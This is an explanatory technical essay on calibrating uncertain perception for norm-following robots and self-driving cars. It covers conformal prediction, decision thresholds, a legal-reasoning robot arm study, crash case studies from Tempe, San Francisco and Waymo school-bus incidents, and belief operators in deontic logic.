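Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the standard definition of perfect calibration. If C is the confidence that a robot reports and Y is 1 when the outcome in question occurs and 0 when it doesn't, then

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1

The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction that came true, and averages the gaps:

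ECE = Σ_m (size of bin m / N) × |fraction true in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

A small ECE can hide a large error. Suppose that the car drives onto the road where only 1% of such situations involve a cyclist, while its software keeps the prior of 10%. It still reports 0.667 after every alarm, although only 15% of the alarms are now correct. Alarms make up just 5.85% of the readings, however, and the error on the others is about 0.01. The ECE is therefore

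0.0585 × 0.51 + 0.9415 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

which looks respectable for a program whose alarms are more than four times too confident.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a probability is informative. On the original road, a program that ignored its camera and always reported 0.1 would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The constant program scores 0.09 and the detector scores 0.04.

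Engineers can often correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the network. Platt scaling, for example, replaces a confidence c with σ(αc + β), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and fits α and β to a set of cases with known outcomes. The correction becomes less reliable as the cases the robot meets later differ more from those used for fitting.

### Fog, repeated frames and unfamiliar objects

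Suppose that in fog the detector misses half of all cyclists, while its false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Then

P(c | no detection) = (0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.050 / 0.905 ≈ 0.055

A program that still assumes the clear-weather hit rate will report 0.0116. If endangering a cyclist has a weight of 50 and failing to yield has a weight of 1, the program calculates an expected weight of 0.58 for moving right. This is less than 1, so the car moves. The correct figure is about 2.8, so the car should have stayed.

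Fog is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers measured a system's error rates and those in which it operates. A car that can recognise fog can switch to the miss rate for fog. If it gives thick fog a probability of 20%, it can use the average of the two miss rates (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18), which yields a probability of 0.021. It can't make these adjustments for a condition that nobody thought to test.

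Repeated readings cause trouble when software treats them as independent. If the detector reports nothing in two frames, and its errors in the two are independent, the probability of a cyclist falls to

(0.10² × 0.10) / (0.10² × 0.10 + 0.95² × 0.90) ≈ 0.0012

But a detector that missed a cyclist because of her dark clothing will probably miss her again a thirtieth of a second later. If the two frames share all their errors, the second adds no information and the figure stays at 0.0116. The true figure lies somewhere between this and the one calculated by assuming independence, and the error from that assumption grows quickly with the number of frames. After ten empty frames, a third of a second of video, the calculation that assumes independence gives odds of about 1 in 50 billion. Sensor fusion has the same problem, because heavy fog can degrade a camera and a lidar together.

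The softmax formula can give a high score to a wrong label when an object is unfamiliar. Suppose a network with the labels cyclist, pedestrian, car and empty road processes an image of a child lying on a skateboard. If the values of z are 1, 0, −1 and 3, the scores are 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.83. The scores have to add up to 1, so the formula divides all the confidence among labels that don't fit. It also ignores the overall level of z. Subtracting 10 from all four values would leave the scores unchanged, so weak evidence for every label can produce the same scores as strong evidence for an empty road. An extra label for "something else" helps if the training images contain enough variety. The author of a norm about cyclists has to decide separately whether it should cover a child on a skateboard.

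### Deliberate deception

People can also cause such errors on purpose. Hiding a cyclist from the detector removes the condition of F(r | c), so the prohibition on moving right no longer detaches. Projecting the image of a cyclist onto an empty lane supplies the condition, so the car stays in its lane and holds up the ambulance. Altering a road sign can also switch a speed limit or a duty to stop on or off. None of these attacks changes the rules, so inspecting the rule base would not reveal them.

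*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Earlier studies had mostly attacked academic models. Some published attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but they did not work well against others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. The study identifies "spatial memorization", a common design in commercial systems, as one probable reason.

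Suppose a system remembers each sign it reads. An attacker trying to hide a sign must then succeed in every frame. If frames are independent, an attack that works in 90% of them succeeds in all of 20 frames only 12% of the time. But memory would help an attacker trying to add a false sign, because an attack that works in only 10% of frames succeeds at least once in 20 frames 88% of the time. Memory is therefore a partial defence at best, and researchers continue to develop new attacks, such as the one in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

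Adding a second kind of sensor is a more general defence. A projected cyclist has no depth and returns no radar echo. Similarly, a sign that was not there last week may conflict with the map, although roadworks also add new signs. Ordinary fusion handles such disagreement badly. It would give the projected cyclist a probability of 0.31, because it treats the missing echo as an ordinary radar miss. That figure relies on error rates from ordinary traffic, which don't apply when somebody chooses when and how the sensor errs.

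### Vision-language models as sensors

Some robots now get their facts from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. A designer could ask one whether a cyclist is on the right and use the answer as the atom. The confidence can come from a number the model writes when prompted for one, or from the probability it assigned to the words of its answer.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with word probabilities on food photographs degraded in six ways. In severe low light, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, while its stated confidence stayed near 0.87. In milder conditions, word probabilities were much more useful than stated confidence. A correct answer had a higher word probability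 than a wrong one more than 90% of the time in most conditions, whereas stated confidence typically did little better than a coin toss. But severe darkness made word probabilities unreliable too, and a recalibration fitted on clean images raised the ECE there from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model. The study used only about 100 pictures per condition and its darkening was artificial, but the advice is sensible for a robot that works at night.

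Word probabilities can also fail on other tasks. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about images but answered only 55.6% of them correctly. A much smaller model was underconfident on another test, with confidence mostly between 0.37 and 0.63 although 92.2% of its answers were right. No single threshold suited either model across both tasks.

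Training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports reducing expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.421 to 0.098 on Qwen3-VL models. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts some doubt on what such training achieves. It varied parts of a model's written reasoning and found that the model's stated confidence in its own vision hardly changed in 64 to 73% of cases, and in 70 to 79% after calibration training. Stated confidence may therefore be right on average without depending much on what the model has written about the particular image.

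Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel tested four of them in simulation, with 500 trials for each set of tasks, and used the average probability of the chosen action tokens (the units in which the models encode movements) as the confidence that the task would succeed. In most of their tests over time, calibration was best near the middle of a task and got worse towards the end, partly because a robot that has already knocked over a bottle can still assign a high probability to its next arm movement. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction reduced the ECE by up to about 40%. Applying Platt scaling to each dimension of movement separately, rather than to all of them together, reduced it by almost 20% in some cases. The tests did not include real sensors, damage or unexpected obstacles.

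Many newer models produce continuous movements and have no token probabilities. For these, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate how familiar the current situation is. They assign a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment of the successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict the list from the robot's internal representation. If a situation occurred n times, the best prediction is the average of n random lists, and the expected square of each entry is 1/n. A large value therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. Platt scaling on successful and failed runs then converts this value into a probability of success. Handing control to an expert when that probability was low led to more successes than never doing so. Unlike softmax, this method can detect that a scene is unfamiliar, but it assumes that familiar situations are the ones in which the robot succeeds.

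### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes scores that may be badly calibrated and returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, 1 − ε. It needs N calibration cases with known labels. For each case, the designer computes a nonconformity score, 1 minus the score that the model gave to the true label. Let q be the nonconformity score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when they are sorted from smallest to largest (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new case, the set is

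C = {all labels whose score is at least 1 − q}

With 99 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest value. Suppose q is 0.8. The set then includes every label with a score of at least 0.2. If a new frame scores 0.62 for empty road, 0.27 for cyclist, 0.08 for pedestrian and 0.03 for car, the set is {empty road, cyclist}, so a cyclist has not been ruled out.

The proof requires that the new case come from the same source as the other 99. Its nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. This holds however accurate the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

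The argument depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. If all 99 come from clear days, foggy frames will land in the last ten places more than 10% of the time, and the output won't show it. The method also fails on unfamiliar objects, because no set can contain a label that isn't on the list.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. Cyclists are present in only 10% of the example's situations, so a program that left "cyclist" out of every set could still be right 90% of the time. For a norm that protects cyclists, the designer should set a separate threshold for that label, using only calibration cases with a cyclist present.

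Sets can also be regions of space. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses camera images to predict regions that will contain a person's joints over the next few moments, and a robot arm can then avoid those regions.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can use conformal sets to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a large language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model lists up to four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option. Conformal prediction then narrows the options to a set, based on the scores. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks a person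 to choose if there are several.

In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was a correct plan in 85% of cases. KnowNo reached 87% and asked for help 67% of the time. A simpler method, which added options until their scores reached a fixed total, asked for help 81% of the time to get the same result. A robot that never asked planned correctly in 62% of cases. With a weaker language model that favoured certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time.

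Ren and colleagues assume that the text description of the scene is correct and that the person answers faithfully. If the detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the set may contain only one option, and the robot will put metal in the microwave without asking. This is a serious gap for a robot bound by norms, because the facts that trigger the norms come from the same detector.

Later systems extend the method. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) lets robots ask each other, as well as people, for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner for use with conformal prediction, but still requires calibration tasks from the same distribution as the tasks used later.

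Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a VLM describe the outcomes and narrow down the options, which include "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movements, and later trains on the correction. The remaining options met the 85% target for including the correct one, both in simulation and on a real arm. On ambiguous instructions, the robot succeeded 15% more often than with an uncalibrated VLM, though on only 20 trials per condition. The guarantee now assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would really do, so it still depends on correct perception.

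*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the level of uncertainty at which the robot calls an expert by calibrating on how often complete runs of a task succeed or fail, instead of on single decisions. Perception errors that make a run fail therefore count towards the measured risk, as long as the calibration runs include the conditions that cause those errors.

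## Turning a probability into a fact that rules can use

An ordinary rule engine, a program that derives duties from norms and atoms, can't use a probability of 0.667 that a cyclist is on the right, because it accepts only true or false. The usual solution is to choose a threshold. The software stores the atom as true if the probability is above the threshold and as false otherwise, and doesn't pass the probability itself to the rule engine.

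With this method, the rule engine needs no changes, and anybody can check afterwards which norms applied and why. Choosing an action also becomes simpler. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that in their logic, once every relevant atom has a truth value, evaluating an action only requires adding up the weights of the norms it breaks, with no need to look for a worst case. But the results depend heavily on the threshold, and a single threshold often has to serve decisions that need different ones.

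### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The software can make two errors. It raises a false alarm if it stores the atom as true when it is false, and it makes a miss if it stores the atom as false when it is true. Let C(false alarm) and C(miss) be the costs of these errors, each measured as the extra cost compared with the action that would have been right. If the atom has probability p, storing "true" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and storing "false" has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Storing "true" is therefore better when

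p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

With the original weights of the traffic example, moving right when a cyclist is there costs 2 instead of 1, and staying when the lane is empty costs 1 instead of 0. Either error therefore costs an extra 1, and the threshold is

p* = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The car should therefore treat the cyclist as present after an alarm (0.667) and as absent after a clear reading (0.0116).

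If the cyclist norm has weight 20 instead, the extra penalty for a miss is 19 and the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05. For any weight W, the threshold is 1/W, which is why a car with a clear reading moved right when W was 80 but not when it was 100.

The threshold also depends on how the designer writes the norm. If the duty to yield already contains the exception, as in O(r | e ∧ ¬c), then staying put breaks no norm when a cyclist is there. The loss from a miss is then 2 rather than 1, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 1/3, although the weights are the same. A programmer who leaves the threshold at a default of 0.5 in effect treats the two errors as equally bad.

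The formula also assumes calibrated probabilities, so the correct threshold can still lead to the wrong action in fog.

### One stored value for several norms

Suppose another norm requires the car to cross the centre line when a cyclist is on the right, to leave more room. Failing to cross when a cyclist is there adds a penalty of 1, while crossing into the path of oncoming traffic when no cyclist is there adds a penalty of 9. The threshold for this norm is therefore 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

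When the detector raises an alarm, the probability of a cyclist is 0.667. The norm against moving right has a threshold of 0.05, so the software should store c as true. The norm about crossing the centre line has a threshold of 0.90, so the software should store c as false. Whichever value it stores, the car will apply one of the norms wrongly. Each norm therefore needs its own threshold. A designer can provide this by storing the probability and comparing it with each norm's threshold, which amounts to giving the rule engine two atoms, "a cyclist is at least 5% likely" and "a cyclist is at least 90% likely".

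Even a separate threshold for each norm isn't enough when a compromise is available. With the exception written into the duty to yield, moving fully right has an expected loss of 2p, holding position has one of 1 − p, and slowing down and edging over has a loss of 0.2 whether or not there is a cyclist. Moving right is best if p is below 0.1, holding position is best if p is above 0.8, and edging over is best in between. But a rule engine holds position if "there is a cyclist" is set to true and moves right if it is set to false, so it never edges over, even though that is the best action after an alarm. The designer could add a third value, "undecided", and a rule for it, but the limits of 0.1 and 0.8 would still be specific to this decision.

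### Conditions with several parts

Thresholds cause a different problem when a norm's condition has several parts. Suppose the car has to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching, no cyclist is on the right and the shoulder is firm enough to drive on. Suppose also that each of these has a probability of 0.9 and that the software accepts anything at or above 0.9. The rule engine then treats the whole condition as true. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them hold is only

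0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

so the condition fails more than one time in four. With ten such atoms, the joint probability would be 0.35. If the atoms aren't independent, the joint probability of three can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, which means that independence is close to the worst case here. To make the whole condition 90% probable, three independent atoms would each need a probability of about 0.965.

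The same thing happens in reverse with "or". Suppose the car must slow down if a child is behind any of the twenty vans parked along a street, and each van has an independent probability of 0.04 of hiding one. With a threshold of 0.05, the software stores "no child" twenty times, and the rule engine concludes that there is no child on the street, but the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. Risk accumulates in a similar way when each of many acts stays below a limit.

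The remedy in both cases is to calculate the probability of the whole condition first and apply the threshold to the result. This takes more work because it requires knowing how the atoms depend on each other.

### A law for a robot arm

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much false atoms harm a robot that otherwise reasons correctly. Their simulated robot arm pushes a 9 cm wide cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each about 13 cm wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, but the law forbids it to enter the centre cell, which lies directly between them.

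The robot sees the scene through a camera. Its learned world model, a neural network, predicts what the scene will look like after a given push, and small additional networks ("probes") read the cube's position and the colour of a sign from the model's internal representation. The planner builds a tree of possible plans of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best plan and then plans again. A legal program checks the predicted positions. Its atoms represent which cell the cube is in, based on a single estimated position with no probability attached.

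The law is written in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule can give way to a stronger one. For example, "the cube must not be in the centre cell" gives way to "if the sign is green, the cube may be in the centre cell". If the sign is yellow, the cube must first visit a yellow cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre so far and red if it hasn't, and a red sign freezes the robot. The law also includes a contrary-to-duty obligation, which requires the robot to move the cube to the nearest legal cell if it is in the centre illegally.

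Waldner and colleagues compared four versions of the robot, with 400 runs of each:

- The "realistic" agent ignores the law.
- The "social" agent discards any push that it predicts will break the law.
- The "deviant" agent treats each predicted violation as a cost, equal to half a cell's width of progress towards the goal.
- The "oracle" follows the law like the social agent but receives the cube's true position from the simulator.

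A run counted as obeying the law if no part of the cube ever entered an illegal cell. The social agent obeyed in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. The oracle, which had the same laws and planner, obeyed in 93%. Learned perception and prediction therefore account for 28.3 percentage points of disobedience, about four times as much as everything else combined.

The logic itself seems to have worked well. When the sign forbade the centre cell, the social agent moved the cube there in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign allowed it. The robot also coped with a change in the law in a separate experiment, where a new rule took effect early in each run and required the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the rule took effect, usually with a green sign that had just stopped applying.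 In three quarters of those 152 runs, the robot had moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step.

The simulator used the cube's true position to determine when the sign should change colour, so perception errors could not affect the timing. This made the task easier than it would be in reality.

### Safety margins

The average error in the predicted position was 3.1 cm. A cube in the middle of a cell has about 2 cm to spare on each side, so an ordinary error can put part of it in the wrong cell. Waldner and colleagues therefore made the social agent plan as if the cube were larger than it is. With a margin of 4 cm, the rate of obedience rose from 64.7% to 88.7%.

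A margin is a threshold expressed as a distance. Suppose the error in the estimated position of the cube's edge follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The probability that the edge is really over the line is 0.5 if the estimate puts it exactly on the line, and about 0.09 if the estimate puts it 4 cm short. Adding a 4 cm margin is therefore like lowering the threshold for "the cube is over the line" from 0.5 to 0.09. A threshold of 0.05 would need a margin of about 4.9 cm.

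Half of the measured errors were below 1.9 cm, but one in ten was at least 6.7 cm and one in a hundred was at least 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 cm would practically never produce an error that large. A margin of a few centimetres would not cover such errors, and a margin of 19 cm would leave the cube nowhere to go. Waldner and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to handle them.

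Margins normally make a robot less effective, because they rule out some actions that would have been fine. In this experiment the robot reached its goal more often with the margin than without it, but probably because a violation turned the sign red and froze the arm. A car gets no such benefit from leaving extra space around a possible cyclist, and it will sometimes fail to use a gap that was wide enough.

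### Repairs for violations that never happened

The contrary-to-duty obligation took effect 129 times for the social agent. In 61 cases the cube was in the centre illegally. In the other 68 the probe had misread its position, so the robot interrupted its task to remove a cube that wasn't in the centre. The rate of obedience doesn't reflect these unnecessary interruptions.

The number of false repair duties was similar for all three agents (68 for the social agent, 57 for the deviant one and 58 for the realistic one), but they made up 53%, 40% and 29% of the respective totals. The social agent, which was the most law-abiding, had the highest proportion. This looks like the base-rate effect that made one in three cyclist alarms wrong. An agent that rarely breaks the law has few real violations to detect, so errors make up a larger share of its detections. If that is the cause, improving a robot's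 compliance without improving its perception will make its repair duties less trustworthy.

### What counts as being in the cell

A rule engine needs a definition of each atom as well as a probability. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" could refer to the whole cube or only its centre point, and it could apply throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored their existing runs under all four readings. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied with this one rule, so the figure for the reading they had actually used (65.5%) differs slightly from the 64.7% for the whole set of laws.

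| Reading of the rule | Social | Deviant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, throughout the push | 65.5% | 44.8% | 11.3% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 83.3% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| Centre point, throughout the push | 94.8% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| Centre point, at rest | 97.8% | 68.0% | 35.2% |

The social agent's score varies by 32.3 percentage points with no change in what the robot did. Perception errors have a smaller effect. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the laxer readings, since a robot that had planned under them would have taken more shortcuts through the edge of the centre cell. Still, we can learn little from a figure such as "65% compliant" unless we know how the engineers interpreted the rule. Waldner and colleagues propose that each rule come with the interpretation its drafters intended.

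The interpretation also affects how much perception errors matter. When a cube is in the middle of a neighbouring cell, its centre is almost 7 cm from the forbidden cell, but its edge is only about 2 cm away. So a 3 cm error matters under the strict reading but usually not under the lax one.

### Tracing an error to its source

The legal program logs every decision with the rule that applied, the atoms that triggered it and the conclusion. Waldner and colleagues compared this log with the true state of the simulation. They attributed an error to perception if a logged atom was false, and would have attributed it to the reasoning if the atoms were true but the conclusion didn't follow from the law. For example, the rule against the centre cell was in force in 841 of the social agent's decisions, and the cube was really outside the centre in 766 of them (91.1%). They traced all 68 false repair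 duties to perception. Logging also adds little time, since the legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push.

This kind of audit needs a record of what was true, which a simulator provides automatically. After a real accident, investigators have to reconstruct it from recordings.

### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On a road, the readings change many times a second, and an atom whose probability is near the threshold can change with them. Suppose the car has just had an alarm and the probability of a cyclist is 0.667. A second later the probability has drifted to 0.61, and a single clear reading then lowers it to 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the stored atom switches from true to false and the prohibition on moving right disappears. Another alarm a second later would restore the prohibition. With a threshold of 0.05,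 the atom would have stayed true throughout.

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software had changed its classification of her several times. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The radar detected her when the car was more than 100 metres away.

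| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
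| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions, but it ignored the previous positions whenever the label changed. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It therefore kept predicting that the woman would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, while she was walking into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, but the car should not have hit a vehicle or a bicycle either, so the software only needed to determine whether something was moving into the car's lane. Each change of label removed the evidence of that movement.

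When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Uber was in effect judging how harmful false alarms would be compared with missed emergencies. The car travelled about 19 metres further during the delay. The human operator was supposed to respond to emergencies when the software did not, but she was looking down towards her phone. Even after the delay, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out hard braking when a collision was no longer avoidable.

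The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor, so the crash can't be blamed on classification alone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### San Francisco, 2023: a collision on the wrong side

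In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid hitting her. But after hitting her and stopping, the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

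The car's response to a collision depended on where the software placed the impact. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, while a side impact triggered pulling over into the outermost lane. The software located the impact using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before it. The woman was lying in the road, mostly hidden from the lidar, with only a raised leg in view on the side of the neighbouring lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over.

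Another false atom contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. Given "side impact" and "not yet in the outermost lane", its rules required it to pull over, so an audit of the reasoning alone would have found nothing wrong.

As in Tempe, the Cruise car's classification of the woman was intermittent. Exponent found that this didn't affect what the car did after the collision, because the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. A designer can sometimes deal with an unreliable atom by writing rules that don't depend on it.

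Applying the threshold formula could also have prevented this accident. Suppose that dragging a person is 99 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then stay put unless the probability that somebody is in front of it or underneath it is below 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The car had just hit an unidentified object, and one of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, so a well-calibrated probability could hardly have been below 0.01.

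### Robotaxis and school buses

In 2025 and 2026, US regulators investigated a series of incidents in which Waymo robotaxis illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. So far, the regulators have not named perception as the cause.

Waymo gave an explanation of this kind for the incident that prompted the first investigation. It said the car had approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Waymo blamed the wider series of incidents on a software issue and announced a recall, as NPR reported in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A software issue could be a fault in perception, in the rules or in planning. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin,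 Texas, reported another violation after that date, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked and what caused the incidents that followed it. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the defect could make cars pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping. A car could do this because it loses track of the bus's signals, or because it detects them but has a faulty rule about when it may continue.

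In one case, a human supplied the false fact. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, as did several human drivers. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

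The assistant's answer was about exactly the atom on which the legal duty depended, and the car then acted as if that atom were false. But people make mistakes, so an answer from a person is evidence with an error rate, just like a reading from a sensor. Suppose the car is 95% sure that the signals are active, and that assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

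(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.39

which is a probability of about 0.28. If passing a bus that is loading children is 19 times as bad as waiting behind one for no reason, the threshold is 0.05, and the car should keep waiting or ask somebody else.

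## Rules that refer to what the robot believes

A designer can write the robot's uncertainty into the condition of a norm, rather than use a threshold to turn probabilities into definite facts. For example, "do not move right if there is a cyclist" becomes "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". The car may be unable to tell whether there is a cyclist, but it can always check whether it can rule one out from its own information.

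### Believing something and not ruling it out

Engesser and Ciabattoni add a belief operator to their logic for this purpose. B c means that the car believes there is a cyclist on the right, and it is true if c holds in every state of the world that the car considers possible. Its dual is

B̂ c = ¬B ¬c

which means that the car does not believe the lane is free of cyclists or, more naturally, that it considers a cyclist possible. B̂ c is true if c holds in at least one of the states the car considers possible. There are now two ways to write the prohibition:

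- F(r | B c): do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist
- F(r | B̂ c): do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist

Suppose the car can't see the right-hand side. It considers both an empty lane and a cyclist possible, so B c is false and B̂ c is true. The first norm forbids nothing, and the second forbids moving right. The choice of operator therefore determines whether the car may steer into a space it hasn't checked. Another drawback of the first norm is that a car with a muddy camera has fewer prohibitions than a car with a clean one, because it forms fewer beliefs about cyclists. Under the second norm, it has more prohibitions.

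A designer can use both operators in the same set of rules. After an alarm, no single stored value of c could give the correct result for both the prohibition on moving right and the duty to cross the centre line. If the prohibition depends on B̂ c and the duty on B c, a car that suspects a cyclist without being sure must not move right and need not cross the line, which is correct for both norms.

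The logic makes the strong assumptions that the car's beliefs never contradict each other and that the car always knows what it does and doesn't believe. Philosophers dispute whether the second assumption holds for people, but Engesser and Ciabattoni consider it reasonable for an artificial agent that has full access to a consistent set of beliefs and reasons perfectly about them. If F(r | B̂ c) is in force and the car considers a cyclist possible, then moving right is forbidden, but the car won't necessarily believe this unless it also believes that the norm exists. For example, a car that has just crossed a border might have the wrong rule book.

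### Choosing the decision with the fewest violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni turn the choice of action into an optimisation problem. The designer supplies the facts that the car can't change (such as e and c), the car's beliefs about them, the decisions that are up to the car (here only r) and the norms, each with a positive whole number as its weight. For a decision d and a state s, let

V(d, s) = total weight of the norms that d violates in s

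An obligation counts as violated if its condition holds and the car doesn't do what it commands, and a prohibition if its condition holds and the car does what it forbids. The objectively optimal decision minimises V(d, s) for the actual state. The subjectively optimal decision minimises the worst case,

max V(d, s) over all states s that are compatible with the car's beliefs

The original norms keep a car with no belief about the cyclist in its lane. Engesser and Ciabattoni then rewrite the norms in terms of belief and give each of them a weight of 1:

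O(r | B e ∧ ¬B̂ c)

F(r | B̂ c)

The car believes that the emergency vehicle is coming and can't rule out a cyclist. The duty to move right therefore doesn't apply, but the prohibition on moving right does, so moving right violates one norm and staying violates none. The number of violations is now the same in every state compatible with the car's beliefs, because those beliefs alone determine which norms apply. The relative weights of the two norms no longer matter either, since the norms can't both apply at once.

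The rewritten norms are tidier, but they can make recurring faults harder to notice. A car that holds up an ambulance violates a norm of weight 1 under the original norms, even when staying is the right choice, but violates nothing under the rewritten ones. It could block ambulances every day because its right-hand camera is badly placed, and its record would show no violations that might prompt someone to move the camera.

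Rewritten norms are also easier to compute with. Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem for which good solvers exist. The solver receives a list of logical clauses. Some are hard, which means that every solution has to satisfy them, and the others are soft, with a penalty for each one that a solution fails to satisfy. The translation works as follows:

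1. Replace every belief in the norms with "true" or "false", so that only the car's decisions remain open.
2. For each norm, add an atom z that means "the car violates this norm", and a hard clause that makes z true exactly when the violation occurs.
3. For each norm, add the soft clause ¬z, with the norm's weight as the penalty.

In the example, the duty's violation condition reduces to "false" and the prohibition's to r. The solver sets r to false, which gives a total penalty of 0. A solver is unnecessary for two options but useful for larger problems, since thirty yes-or-no decisions have over a billion combinations. The translation into MaxSAT is fast, but solving the resulting problem can take very long in the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the method or tested how it scales. The method works only for norms about the robot's own beliefs. For other norms,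 the robot would have to compare many possible states for each decision.

### When the two optima coincide

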